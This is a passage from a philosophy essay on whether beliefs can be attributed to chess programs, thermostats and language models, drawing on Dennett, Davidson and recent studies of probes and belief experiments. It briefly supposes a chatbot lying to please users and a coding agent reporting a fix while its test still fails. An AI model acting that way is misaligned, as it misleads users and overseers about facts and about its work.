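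Both patterns are real. Brown might call Jones's pattern an illusion, but Jones couldn't keep winning money by betting on it if it were. The patterns don't conflict, since Brown can accept everything Jones says about the bars and add what he has discovered about the exceptions. To show that there can be rival interpretations of a person, Dennett needed a case in which neither interpreter could simply add to what the other says.

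Dennett therefore imagined Jones and Brown interpreting a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she thinks and wants, but each simplifies her in his own way, and treats as noise some of what the other treats as pattern. One expects her to order steak when the other expects lobster. They might even disagree about whether she will kill herself. Each expects some mistakes, so neither gives up his interpretation after one wrong prediction.

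Suppose both interpreters predict Ella's behaviour about equally well over many years, and neither can find a pattern in his own mistakes that would help him improve. Dennett held that there is then no deeper fact about which interpretation describes her real beliefs. Not every interpretation is defensible, though. If an interpreter explained away each failed prediction with a new story about what Ella must have been thinking, his description would soon be as long as the behaviour he had set out to summarise.

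Ten years earlier, Dennett had thought that radically different interpretations of a human being were possible in principle but hardly worth worrying about in practice. He credited the computer scientist John McCarthy with a comparison to codebreaking, in which a longer message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions. Jones and Brown don't contradict this, because their interpretations of Ella are nearly the same.

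They do differ from the interpretations that Davidson compared with temperature scales. We will expect a speaker to say and do the same things whether we take "Rome" to refer to the city or to a patch of sea 100 miles south of it. Davidson assumed that equally good interpretations always record the same facts about a person. Dennett thought that Davidson had overlooked cases like Ella's, in which two real patterns conflict, and so complained that Davidson made attitudes too real.

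### A chess program's next move

Davidson replied that prediction was "something of a red herring". We can't predict anything from a list of someone's beliefs and desires without a theory of how they lead to action, and to predict plausibly, we also need to know how strong they are. Two people could therefore agree about all of Ella's attitudes and still predict different things. Davidson concluded that different predictions don't show that two interpretations conflict.

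Chess programs are a good test of this reply. Byrne mentions Dennett's well-known example of a program that we might describe as thinking it should get its queen out early. Suppose Jones says a program mainly wants to attack the king with its queen, while Brown says it mainly wants to capture pieces. They both try to predict 1,000 of its moves.

| | Number of moves | Jones is right | Brown is right |
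|---|---|---|---|
| They predict the same move | 800 | 700 | 700 |
| They predict different moves | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 780 | 780 |

Both do far better than chance, since a player often has about thirty legal moves. In the next position, Jones expects the queen to give check, while Brown correctly expects a knight to take a pawn.

Dennett would say that this doesn't refute Jones, who expected to be wrong about 220 times in 1,000 and may well be right in the next disagreement. Davidson would say that Jones's mistake could lie in his theory and not in the desire he attributes to the program. Someone else could agree with Jones that the program wants to attack the king, but predict the capture because she thinks the program looks far enough ahead to see that the attack would fail.

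Davidson is right that a difference in prediction doesn't have to come from a difference in attitudes, but it can. If Jones and Brown make the same assumptions about how far ahead the program looks and how it chooses, they disagree about the next move only because they attribute different desires to it. Dennett could also make his case without different predictions. He had earlier described two people who agree about everything a machine will do but disagree about which of its outputs are errors. Suppose a shop till prints £99.99 for every bill above that amount. We could say that it adds and gets large bills wrong, or that it calculates the total capped at £99.99 and makes no errors.

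Davidson thought Dennett had given no reason to deny that there are objective grounds for choosing one interpretation over the other. Suppose we look inside a chess program and find that it scores positions by giving set numbers of points for captured pieces and for threats to the king. We might then say that it will sacrifice a pawn, but not a knight, for an attack. If this interpretation predicts better than Jones's or Brown's and is just as easy to use, they both missed something, and their equal scores were a sign of ignorance, not of indeterminacy.

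The program's choices might instead depend on thousands of small adjustments, so that no short description of what it wants predicts them better than Jones or Brown does. We could still predict every move by running the program, but we would no longer be taking the intentional stance. Dennett seems right that there would then be nothing more to discover about what the program wants, but it doesn't follow that both interpretations are correct. A cautious interpreter could attribute only what Jones and Brown agree on, and make no prediction about the other 200 moves. She would make 80 fewer correct predictions than either of them, and 120 fewer wrong ones. What she attributes would be a fact about the program on both interpretations, much as Davidson looked for what stays the same when we change scales.

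Davidson also denied that beliefs could be patterns. Patterns are abstract, like shapes, and he thought abstract things cause nothing, whereas a belief that a bridge is unsafe can cause someone to walk the long way round. Dennett had anticipated this objection. A sign in English saying "Free Lunch" will fill a restaurant in New York more reliably than one in Tokyo. Changing what passers-by understand the sign to mean affects the size of the crowd much more than changing the colour of the letters. In Dennett's view, we have found a cause when we can make this kind of difference by experiment. The two disagree less on this point than they seem to, since Davidson answered that if having a belief means exhibiting a certain pattern, and people really do exhibit it, then beliefs are not second-rate.

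### How real are beliefs?

Dennett had earlier compared beliefs with centres of gravity. One critic objected that centres of gravity are only useful fictions, and another that they are perfectly real. Dennett replied with the example of the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost, which is as well defined as a centre of gravity but useless. He thought we take centres of gravity seriously because they help us describe real forces, and should take beliefs seriously for a similar reason.

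Dennett placed his own view in the middle of a range of five views. Fodor, whom he considered the strongest realist, held that beliefs are structures in the brain, written in a "language of thought". On this view, the pattern we notice in people's behaviour is a blurred version of a sharper one inside their heads. The program made the noisy pictures in the same way, starting with perfect bars and then adding errors.

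But bars can also appear without any such original. Dennett made another picture by scattering black dots most thickly around five evenly spaced lines. He then repeatedly chose three dots in a vertical row at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. The blurred bands gradually became bars with sharp edges, although no step drew a bar. He thought language might sharpen beliefs and desires in a similar way. In one of his examples, a customer asks for baked beans and the waiter says, "Yes sir. How many?" Any number the customer gives will be more exact than what he wanted when he sat down. Dennett expected some loose version of Fodor's hypothesis to prove correct, but he insisted that the pattern in behaviour is real whether or not it does.

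Davidson comes next in the range, because he held that people really have the attitudes we describe, even if we can describe them in more than one way. Dennett called his own position "mild realism". He considered the American philosopher Richard Rorty less of a realist still, since Rorty held that the pattern exists only in the eye of the beholder. Dennett replied that Rorty could not then explain how interpreting people differs from astrology, which has made money for people who sell horoscopes but not for anyone who bets on them.

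Paul Churchland, a Canadian philosopher, went furthest and denied that there are beliefs. He agreed that talk of beliefs predicts behaviour remarkably well, but he expected neuroscience to find a pattern that predicted it so much better that we would abandon the idea of beliefs. Dennett accepted that a detailed enough description of the brain would predict more. But that description might be as cumbersome as a list of 900 dots, and we don't stop believing in tables because physicists can describe them more accurately.

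This range combines two questions that Davidson wanted to separate, whether people have beliefs and whether we always have objective grounds for choosing between conflicting accounts of what they believe. Dennett and Davidson both answered yes to the first but disagreed about the second. Someone could agree with Dennett about the second and still think that most of Ella's beliefs are as real as Fodor supposed.

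### The thermostat objection

If successful prediction is all that matters, a thermostat seems to have beliefs. We can say it switched on the boiler because it believed the room was too cold and wanted it warmer. Dennett didn't think his view implied that everything has beliefs. We could say a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already knew it wouldn't move, so the intentional stance doesn't improve our prediction.

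Dennett accepted that the thermostat has something like beliefs, though it is hard to say what they are about. If we connected the same device to a float in a water tank, it would control the water level instead. Its states could therefore mean "too cold", "too low" or many other things, depending on what we attach it to.

He then imagined giving the device eyes to recognise people shivering, ears to hear them say how cold they are, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg will be cold in December. It also learns to choose fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each improvement makes it harder to put the device to another use, and so leaves fewer things that its states could be about. Eventually we can hardly interpret its states as anything but beliefs about the temperature of a room, although Dennett thought other interpretations would always be possible in principle. He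 saw "no magic moment" at which such a device begins to have real beliefs.

Even Bennett, a sympathetic critic, thought Dennett had conceded too much. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) proposed that we may attribute beliefs and desires only if they unify behaviour that would otherwise seem unrelated. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so we don't need to mention what the creature wants. But if an animal digs, climbs, stalks and steals in response to many different sights and smells, the simplest thing these episodes have in common may be that the animal is doing what it thinks will bring it food.

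Bennett's condition rules out the thermostat, and Dennett had a good reason to accept it. "It switches on the boiler below 18 degrees" is shorter than any story about what the thermostat believes and wants, so the story saves nothing compared with the mechanical description. Bennett agreed that things can meet the condition to different degrees, but pointed out that some things can still fail to meet it at all.

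Others doubt that we need a boundary. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) argued that words like "belief" have meaning only in approximate theories, and that demanding a test for every conceivable case would destroy them. In *Large Language Models* (2023), van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues similarly ask when it is reasonable to credit chatbots with understanding, rather than whether their understanding is "real".

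Bennett's condition does not rule out Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a list of every sensible conversation. Attributing opinions to the machine unifies an enormous variety of replies and lets us predict them from a far shorter description than the list. Dennett's standard therefore counts the machine as a believer.

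## Whether an artificial system can be interpreted as having beliefs

Block's machine only types, but by Dennett's standard that is enough for it to have beliefs. Davidson required more in two 1990 papers, "Turing's Test" and "Representation and Interpretation". He argued that an artificial system could think, but that an interpreter could never establish this from conversation alone. The interpreter would also have to see how the system's words connect with the world, know something about its past, and find that it had a great many other thoughts.

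### What a typed conversation leaves out

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a woman and a computer, both out of sight, and has to work out which is which. The woman tries to help him, while the computer's program is designed to fool him. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer could have at least a 30 percent chance of fooling an average questioner in a five-minute conversation.

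Davidson simplified Turing's imitation game, because a computer might think and still be easy to tell from a person. In his version, an interpreter talks to a single object and has to decide whether it is thinking. Suppose it replies in faultless English and seems to know a lot about the world. Davidson agreed that this couldn't be an accident and that somebody's thinking must be responsible for the replies, but he pointed out that it might be the programmer's. A programmer who understands English could give the object rules about which words go with which. The object could follow these rules without connecting any word to anything outside the conversation, in which case it wouldn't mean anything by its sentences, even though they would have a meaning.

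Davidson thought Turing's questioner could observe too little from the outside, whereas some critics had objected that Turing judged minds only from the outside. Reading the program wouldn't help, since it determines which symbols to produce but doesn't specify what they stand for. Davidson imagined a builder who copies a real person molecule by molecule. Such a builder could know everything about how the copy works without knowing what it was thinking.

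### Dogs and cogs

Davidson thought an interpreter needs a three-way connection between herself, whatever she is interpreting and a world they share, which he called *triangulation*. Suppose Anna says "dog" whenever a dog walks past. Light from the dog enters her eyes and stimulates her optic nerves before she speaks, so her word could be about any stage in this process. Ben, who is also watching, responds both to the dog and to what Anna does when it appears. The dog is the only thing that prompts both of them, so he can take her word to be about dogs and not about something in her eyes. If they later respond differently to the same animal, they can wonder which of them is wrong. Davidson thought that nobody could have beliefs without some idea of being mistaken.

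Davidson thought that what a computer means by its words depends partly on how it came to use them. We could attach a camera to a computer and program it to produce "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in view, but he didn't think this would be enough for it to mean what we mean by that sentence. He borrowed an example from Putnam about imaginary animals called cogs, which look exactly like dogs. A man who has only ever met cogs, and calls them "dogs", sees a real dog and says, "That's a dog." He is mistaken, because his word applies to cogs, even though he would say the same things as we would when shown the same animals. If a computer has never encountered either animal, nothing in its past determines which of them its word is about.

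The copy of Davidson that lightning created in a swamp has no thoughts for the same reason. Davidson didn't object to its strange origin, and he thought it wouldn't matter if a thinker were made of silicon or reconstituted orange juice.

If engineers train a robot among dogs for a year and then copy its software into a second robot, the second robot responds to dogs as it does because of what happened to the first. Davidson's swamp duplicate, created by lightning, resembles him only by coincidence. So Davidson could consistently accept that the second robot has thoughts about dogs, provided that the first robot's history can count as part of the second's.

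Davidson also held that having one belief requires having many. In his example, a traveller learns from a computer that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays. The computer doesn't believe this, in his view, because it doesn't know what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Similarly, to want to win, a chess computer would need a general idea of winning and other desires that might compete with this one. Until a system has something like this background, he thought, we can say it contains information about flights but not that it knows anything about them.

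### Which of these conditions current systems meet

A chatbot such as ChatGPT depends on a *language model*, a neural network that has learned to predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next after a text such as "The cat sat on the". The chatbot selects a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers usually train the model further on ratings of its replies, so that it produces more replies that people like.

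Chatbots come closest to meeting the condition about background beliefs. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) describes an informal test in which he asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married. It named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. In reply to further questions, it said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was also in Berdychiv, and that someone wanting to visit the town where he married should go there. Davidson's flight computer could do nothing like this. In another trial, however, ChatGPT said the wedding was in Paris.

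The condition about history is harder to assess. People who had seen dogs wrote much of the text about them, so a causal chain runs from dogs, through writers, to the model. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that such a chain may be enough. They discuss Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's example of a brilliant octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the people who send messages along it. They have no firm view on whether the octopus can think about catapults when one of these people writes about a new one. But they point out that the octopus might work out what kind of world would produce such messages, much as scientists infer the existence of things too small to see.

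Davidson allowed that we can think about things we have never encountered, but only because we have encountered others. The octopus has at least encountered fish and seaweed, but a model that has processed only text has no such starting point, so it seems to fail Davidson's condition.

Many current systems process images as well as text. Google's PaLM-E connected a language model to a robotic arm that could find a bag of crisps on a counter and pick it up. *Coding agents* use a language model to write software, run tests on it and revise it when the tests fail. An engineer and a coding agent can open the same files. If the agent reports that it has fixed a fault but the test still fails, the engineer can point this out and the agent can try again. This is closer to triangulation than anything Turing's questioner could observe, although the engineer and the agent share only what is on a computer.

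Davidson also required a thinker to be able to learn. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that someone has a belief only if she can change it when she gets strong evidence against it. Developers usually stop adjusting a chatbot's network before people use it, which seems to count against chatbots having beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a chatbot can still respond to examples and corrections during a conversation. It may lose what it has learned when the conversation ends, but people forget things too. Some systems also keep information from one conversation to the next. Frankish mentions Replika, a chatbot that collects information about individual users and adjusts its replies to them.

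Davidson thought it made most sense to treat having thoughts as a matter of degree, as we do with a growing child. By his standards, a coding agent that responds to its own failures is a better candidate for having beliefs than a chatbot trained only on text. The agent still falls well short of a person, whose beliefs about dogs are connected to years of stroking them and running away from them.

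### A new name for Robespierre

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call their version of this view *bibliotechnism*. It holds that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that any meaning in their output comes from the meaning of human writing. Similarly, a photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, although the photocopier has no thoughts about him.

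Language models often produce sentences that nobody has written before, and Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnism can explain why these sentences are meaningful. They imagine a simple program that replaces the name in a sentence with another name from its data. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because its words and structure come from people.

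New *names* are harder for bibliotechnism to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who published a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was arrested and executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had called him that before, so the name can't have got its reference from earlier use by people. In their second example, a model draws a picture out of typed characters, names the parts and uses those names to describe the picture. Nobody could have written about these parts before the model drew them.

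On a standard theory, giving something a name requires an intention to use the name for it. There is no puzzle if chatbots have intentions. If they don't, the intention has to come from somewhere else, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- *The people who rated the model's replies.* But a model without this extra training could probably invent names just as well.
- *The model's creators.* But one team might build a model to chat, and another might build the same model to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first model's names referred to anything.
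- *The user who asked for the name.* But a random process could produce the same request by chance.
- *The reader.* But then a sentence that the wind happened to trace in sand would mean something too.

They conclude that the examples give us some evidence that language models have attitudes.

This evidence seems weak to me only if a simpler machine could do the same.

A simpler machine could also produce a new name that seems to refer to someone. Suppose a program picks an encyclopaedia entry at random and replaces the person's name throughout with an invented one. If it picked the entry on Robespierre, the result would seem to refer to him just as much as ChatGPT's story did, but nobody would credit the program with intentions. We would say that the program's author intended the new name to stand for whoever the entry was about. A user who asks ChatGPT for a new name has a similar intention.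 In the case of the random request, a defender of bibliotechnism can deny that the new name refers to anybody, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this denial.

An interpretationist can attribute beliefs to a language model if doing so explains its behavior well, judged by how accurate the explanation is, how many situations it covers and how easily we can use it. Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask it to describe Lu. It may reply that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. In principle we could predict this reply by working through the network's calculations, but nobody could do so in practice. It is much easier to predict it by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor and knows what professors do. This explanation would fail if the model's answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent. If its answers about everything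 were like that, interpretationists would conclude that it had no beliefs at all.

### Which kind of bat?

Other philosophers accept that meaning requires intentions and draw the opposite conclusion about chatbots. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) describe a woman, Sita, who says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks she has seen an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that what Sita said is false, even though her listeners would take her to mean the cricket bat. If so, what she said depends on what she intended.

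Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the argument to words that aren't ambiguous. Sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves, and people could have used any word according to countless conventions. A speaker's intentions help determine which convention she is following. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models can't have such intentions, partly because the models learn only from text. They conclude that the models' outputs are meaningless, although readers can still use them to form true beliefs.

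Lederman and Mahowald think that a word in a model's output can inherit its meaning from human writing without any further intention. This is less plausible for the ambiguous word "bat", because the model has learned from sentences about both animals and sport. We could try to settle which meaning applies by asking the model whether the bat was asleep. If it replies that the bat was hanging upside down, it seems to have meant the animal.

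But the chatbot may have settled on the animal only when we asked. To check, we could regenerate the answer several times from the original sentence. If some answers describe an animal and others a cricket bat, nothing about the chatbot determined which it meant. If it always describes an animal, we have evidence much like our evidence about Sita. So it seems too strong to call every output meaningless for lack of an intention. The argument from text-only training also doesn't apply to systems that learn from images.

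### What a chatbot wants

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the fullest attribution of mental states to chatbots. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the argument as moving from the premise that chatbots answer questions and make suggestions to the conclusion that they have beliefs and desires. Beliefs alone don't explain why anyone speaks, because someone who answers a question normally both knows something and wants to convey it. Davidson would have challenged the argument's premise, since he thought that even "playing chess" was a metaphor when applied to computers.

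Frankish attributes a vast number of beliefs to chatbots but only one basic desire. He follows Dennett in attributing whatever attitudes help us predict a system, and he thinks we could hardly have predicted ChatGPT's answers about Balzac without supposing it believed that Balzac married in Berdychiv. But people inform, advise and warn each other because they need other people's cooperation. A language model has no needs, so Frankish sees no reason to think it wants to communicate.

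Frankish compares a chatbot to a chess computer. We can predict the computer's moves by supposing that it wants to play chess, without supposing that it enjoys the game or hopes to impress anyone. He proposes that a chatbot similarly wants to play the *chat game*, in which the player has to produce replies that are informative, truthful, relevant and clear. On this view, when ChatGPT said where Balzac married, it was making what it took to be a good move in the game rather than trying to inform him.

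There are several rival accounts of what a chatbot wants. Suppose a user shows the chatbot a clumsy poem and asks whether to enter it in a competition.

| What the chatbot wants | What we would expect |
|---|---|
| To play the chat game | A clear and truthful answer that the poem is weak |
| To help the user | The same answer, with advice on improving the poem |
| To please the user | Praise |
| To play a character | Whatever the character would say |
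| To predict text | Whatever would probably come next in text like this |

One reply can't show which account is right, because a helpful chatbot might sometimes give praise as encouragement, and a character might be helpful. But the accounts differ enough for us to compare them over many conversations. Frankish allows that the prediction account might also fit, but finds it much less useful because we would have to attribute extremely detailed beliefs about word sequences before we could predict anything. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a stable desire to please the user might explain why a chatbot gives different answers to different people, in which case its inconsistency would be a sign that it lies rather than that it has no beliefs.

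Frankish's argument from needs is not convincing. A chess computer has no needs either, and he still says it has a desire to play. If we can predict a chatbot's behaviour better by assuming it wants to help than by assuming it wants to play the chat game, his own approach favours attributing the desire to help.

His argument from simplicity is better. If the chat game explains everything a chatbot does, we have no reason to attribute other desires to it. We attribute more to people because their speech is connected with so much else they do. But this is also becoming true of some artificial systems. If a coding agent finds that a test has failed, opens another file and tries a different repair, a desire to make the software work explains its choice of file much better than a desire to give cooperative replies.

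Goldstein and Levinstein still leave open whether such agents have beliefs and desires, partly because an agent gets its goals from the user's instructions. This seems a minor problem, because an employee can want to finish a job that somebody else chose. The philosopher Raphaël Millière raises a more serious doubt. He argues that training produces shallow tendencies that depend on how users phrase their requests. If small changes in wording can change what an agent pursues, we have less reason to say it wanted anything in particular.

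### The network, the conversation and the character

To say what a chatbot believes, we first have to decide what we are interpreting. Frankish mentions several possibilities, including the abstract model, a copy running on a particular machine, and the short-lived activity of that copy during one conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein consider treating each conversation as a separate agent. On this view, one agent might want to beat you at chess and have no interest in the poem another was writing yesterday.

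An interpreter could also consider the character that a chatbot presents. *Role play with large language models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, proposes that we think of a chatbot as playing a part. For example, a user might ask one to play an astronomer from 1400 and then ask about the sun.

| Subject | What it believes about the sun | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
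| The trained network, across all its conversations | Perhaps nothing definite, since its output depends on the prompt | Perhaps nothing beyond producing text that fits |
| The system in this conversation | The earth goes round the sun | To play the astronomer convincingly |
| The astronomer | The sun goes round the earth | To explain the heavens |

Two interpreters who give the last two answers don't disagree, because one is describing the performer and the other the part. In the same way, we can say that Macbeth wants to be king without saying that the actor playing him does. The two answers also aren't equally correct interpretations of the kind Davidson compared with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, because those have to be interpretations of the same subject. Interpreters disagree only if they are describing the same subject, for example if one thinks that the system in this conversation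 really has lost track of the fact that the earth moves and the other thinks it hasn't.

We could test that by asking the chatbot to stop playing the astronomer. With a human actor, we can also wait until the performance is over. But on the role-play view, the helpful assistant that a chatbot normally presents is also a character, so the request may only replace one character with another. If all the characters share only a store of information, it may be better to attribute beliefs to them, as we do in fiction, than to look for a performer with its own opinions.

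Shanahan and his colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a guessing game in which a chatbot has to think of an object and answer yes-or-no questions about it. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user generates this reply again, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, because it had never chosen one. A chatbot that wrote down its choice in hidden notes before the game began could avoid this, and we would have better grounds for saying that it had an object in mind all along.

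### Reasonable sentences from human writing

An ordinary interpreter would assume that the chatbot had chosen an object at the start, because a sensible person would have chosen one. Charity would mislead her here. We can expect similar mistakes in other cases, because people wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and they wrote it while thinking about things and trying to make sense to each other. A system that imitates this text well will produce coherent, reasonable sentences whatever is happening inside it.

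A recording of a good lecture is coherent too, but we credit the thoughts to the lecturer, not the recording. Chatbots, unlike recordings, can answer new questions, but coherent speech is still weaker evidence of beliefs in a chatbot than in a person, because there is another possible explanation for it. Davidson made a related point about how speakers learn their words. We can safely assume that a person we meet learned the word "dog" in the usual way, from dogs, but we can't assume this about an artefact that uses the word just as well.

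Grandy's principle of humanity faces a different problem, because it is unclear what it would mean for a person to be in a chatbot's circumstances. If a chatbot produces the sentence "I love the smell of rain", a person in its position, with no nose and no memory of weather, would be unlikely to believe it. If we instead imagine that a person with an ordinary life wrote the sentence, we are interpreting that person rather than the chatbot.

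Human-like mistakes are no more reliable a guide to whether a system has beliefs. If a chatbot judges that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, it may be reasoning by resemblance, as Tversky and Kahneman thought their students were, or it may be reproducing an answer that people often give. If it gets the question right, it may understand the probability rule or may have learned the answer from one of the many discussions of the experiment. We can tell more from a question that nobody has written about, or from a task where a plausible-sounding answer is not enough.

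An interpreter of a chatbot still needs charity, but she should count its coherence as evidence of belief only where imitation wouldn't have produced it. When a coding agent predicts that a change will make a test pass, whether the test passes doesn't depend on how sensible the prediction sounded. If the agent is usually right about unfamiliar software, and revises its plans when it is wrong, its success is much harder to explain as imitation of other people's good sense.

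## What experiments on language models show about rival interpretations

Researchers look for evidence of beliefs in language models' behavior and internal calculations, and often find that several interpretations fit. Two of these may be the same interpretation in different notations, or competing hypotheses that nobody has tested yet. If they are neither, the indeterminacy is real.

### Sixteen questions about one patient

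If a model has a definite degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease, we should be able to predict its answers to many questions about her from a single number. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on nine models in three areas:

- *Medicine*: whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, given data from an American health survey.
- *Werewolf*: whether one player in a game is secretly the werewolf, given what another player could see of the game.
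- *Social science*: which of two versions of an experiment gave the higher average result.

Each model answered 16 questions about each of 500 cases from each area. One question asked for a probability, two asked the model to choose between five degrees of likelihood, and 13 asked for a decision. Twelve of the decision questions also included the stakes, which were described in three ways. For example, the model might be told to act if the probability is above 20 percent, told that missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or given a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one if she doesn't. Anyone who wants the best result on average should make the same decision all three times.

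Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to estimate a number between 0 and 1 for each case, then used those numbers to predict the model's other answers. When a capable model answered two cases differently, the predictions put them in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Predictions for capable models stayed accurate in areas and for descriptions of the stakes that they had left out when fitting their statistical model. Weaker models were much less predictable.

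For the best models, one answer, the stated probability, gave more than 90 percent as much improvement over guessing as all the other answers combined.

These results would mean little if the number could relate to the answers in any way, because one number could then encode any set of answers. The digits of 0.0110100110010110, for example, could record 16 answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Smolin and Wilder therefore required that a higher number never make a model less likely to take an action such as ordering the test. Describing each case with two numbers instead of one didn't noticeably improve their predictions.

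The experiment is limited because all the questions about a case concern one yes-or-no fact and the stakes are imaginary. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that we can offer a language model a bet but can't pay it, and that it might not care about money. A spreadsheet that calculated each patient's risk and compared it with a threshold would also be highly predictable, but few people would say it had beliefs. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that the models have beliefs. Still, the methods of decision theory now look better able to reveal what capable models believe than Herrmann and Levinstein expected. They had thought language models' behaviour was too limited for this.

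A language model's decisions alone leave room for rival interpretations. Suppose the decisions are what we would expect if the model gave a patient odds of 4 to 1 of having the disease, or 80 percent. They would fit equally well if we squared all the model's odds, making this patient's 16 to 1, or about 94 percent, and also squared the odds at which the model acts. If we reinterpret the model's stated probabilities in the same way, we have only changed the notation, as Zynda did with his degrees of belief from 1 to 10.

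We get a real disagreement if we take the stated probabilities at face value. Some weaker models needed to be more confident before they would act when Smolin and Wilder described the decision as a bet. Suppose one of them states a probability of 30 percent but refuses a bet that it should accept at anything above 20 percent. It may believe 30 percent and bet badly, or dislike risk, or use "30 percent" for a lower degree of belief than we do. The last possibility is like the case of the man who used "yawl" to mean a ketch. We could test these undecided hypotheses by asking the model about dice to see how it uses percentages, and by varying the payoffs to see whether it avoids risk. The mismatch largely disappeared in the strongest models.

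A model's degree of belief can also change as it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five different pieces of reasoning about the same patient's case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. So the question of what a model believes about a patient may have no single answer unless we specify the conversation.

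### A log of a system's thoughts

Lewis's interpreter knew every physical fact about Karl, which no real interpreter of a person could do. Engineers come much closer with a neural network, because they can record all its *activations*, the numbers its units compute as it processes text. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposed using these records to work out a system's attitudes. He calls this *propositional interpretability*.

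Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, a running list of what a system believes and wants. The log of a chess program might record that the program has the goal of winning, judges it 80 percent likely that moving its queen to a certain square will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. The list could never be complete, because each belief commits the system to countless others, so he suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most important ones.

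A list of active concepts would not be enough to interpret a system. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active, we don't know whether the system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". We also need to know its attitude to what it represents, such as whether it believes an earthquake has happened or wants one to happen.

Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of evidence about what an internal state represents: *information*, which is what the state varies with, and *use*, which is what the state does to the rest of the system. Researchers often look for information with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a fact from a network's activations. For example, one team trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes to read from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. When they altered the activations so that the probe read a black piece as white,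 the network chose moves that suited the altered board. The activations therefore carried information about the board and also affected the network's moves.

Even here, researchers can describe the board in more than one way. Friedman and Duede (2026) note in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that probes give very different results if we label the Othello board from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, instead of by colour. As descriptions of the board, "black" and "mine" are notational variants, because we can convert one into the other if we know whose turn it is. But they are competing hypotheses about how the network stores the board, and the probes give us evidence about which is right.

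Chalmers also describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but when given a sentence beginning "Rome has a tower called", it didn't name the Eiffel Tower. We can list which prompts bring out the change and which don't, but it is hard to see what further fact could settle whether the model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. This looks like real indeterminacy, and Davidson's view would lead us to expect it when a state has lost many of the connections that make it the belief it is.

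Thought logging is still a long way off. Chalmers observes that researchers usually have to train a separate probe for each proposition, and that probes don't obviously work for goals. To train a probe, researchers also need to know the right answers, which is easy for Othello but difficult for most of what we would want to ask a language model.

### Training a probe to be consistent

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to identify what a model represents as true without using the correct answers. They relied on the coherence half of the principle of charity, assuming that a model that represents a statement as true won't also represent its denial as true.

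They began with yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and gave the model each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No". From each set of activations they subtracted the average for that answer, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which word came last. Their probe multiplies every activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is true. We can call this probability p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training adjusts the weights to make the average of this *loss* over all the questions as small as possible:

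loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second part is the square of the smaller probability, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

| What the probe does | p⁺ | p⁻ | First part | Second part | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts "Yes" and rejects "No" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Stays undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
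| Rejects both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Accepts both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

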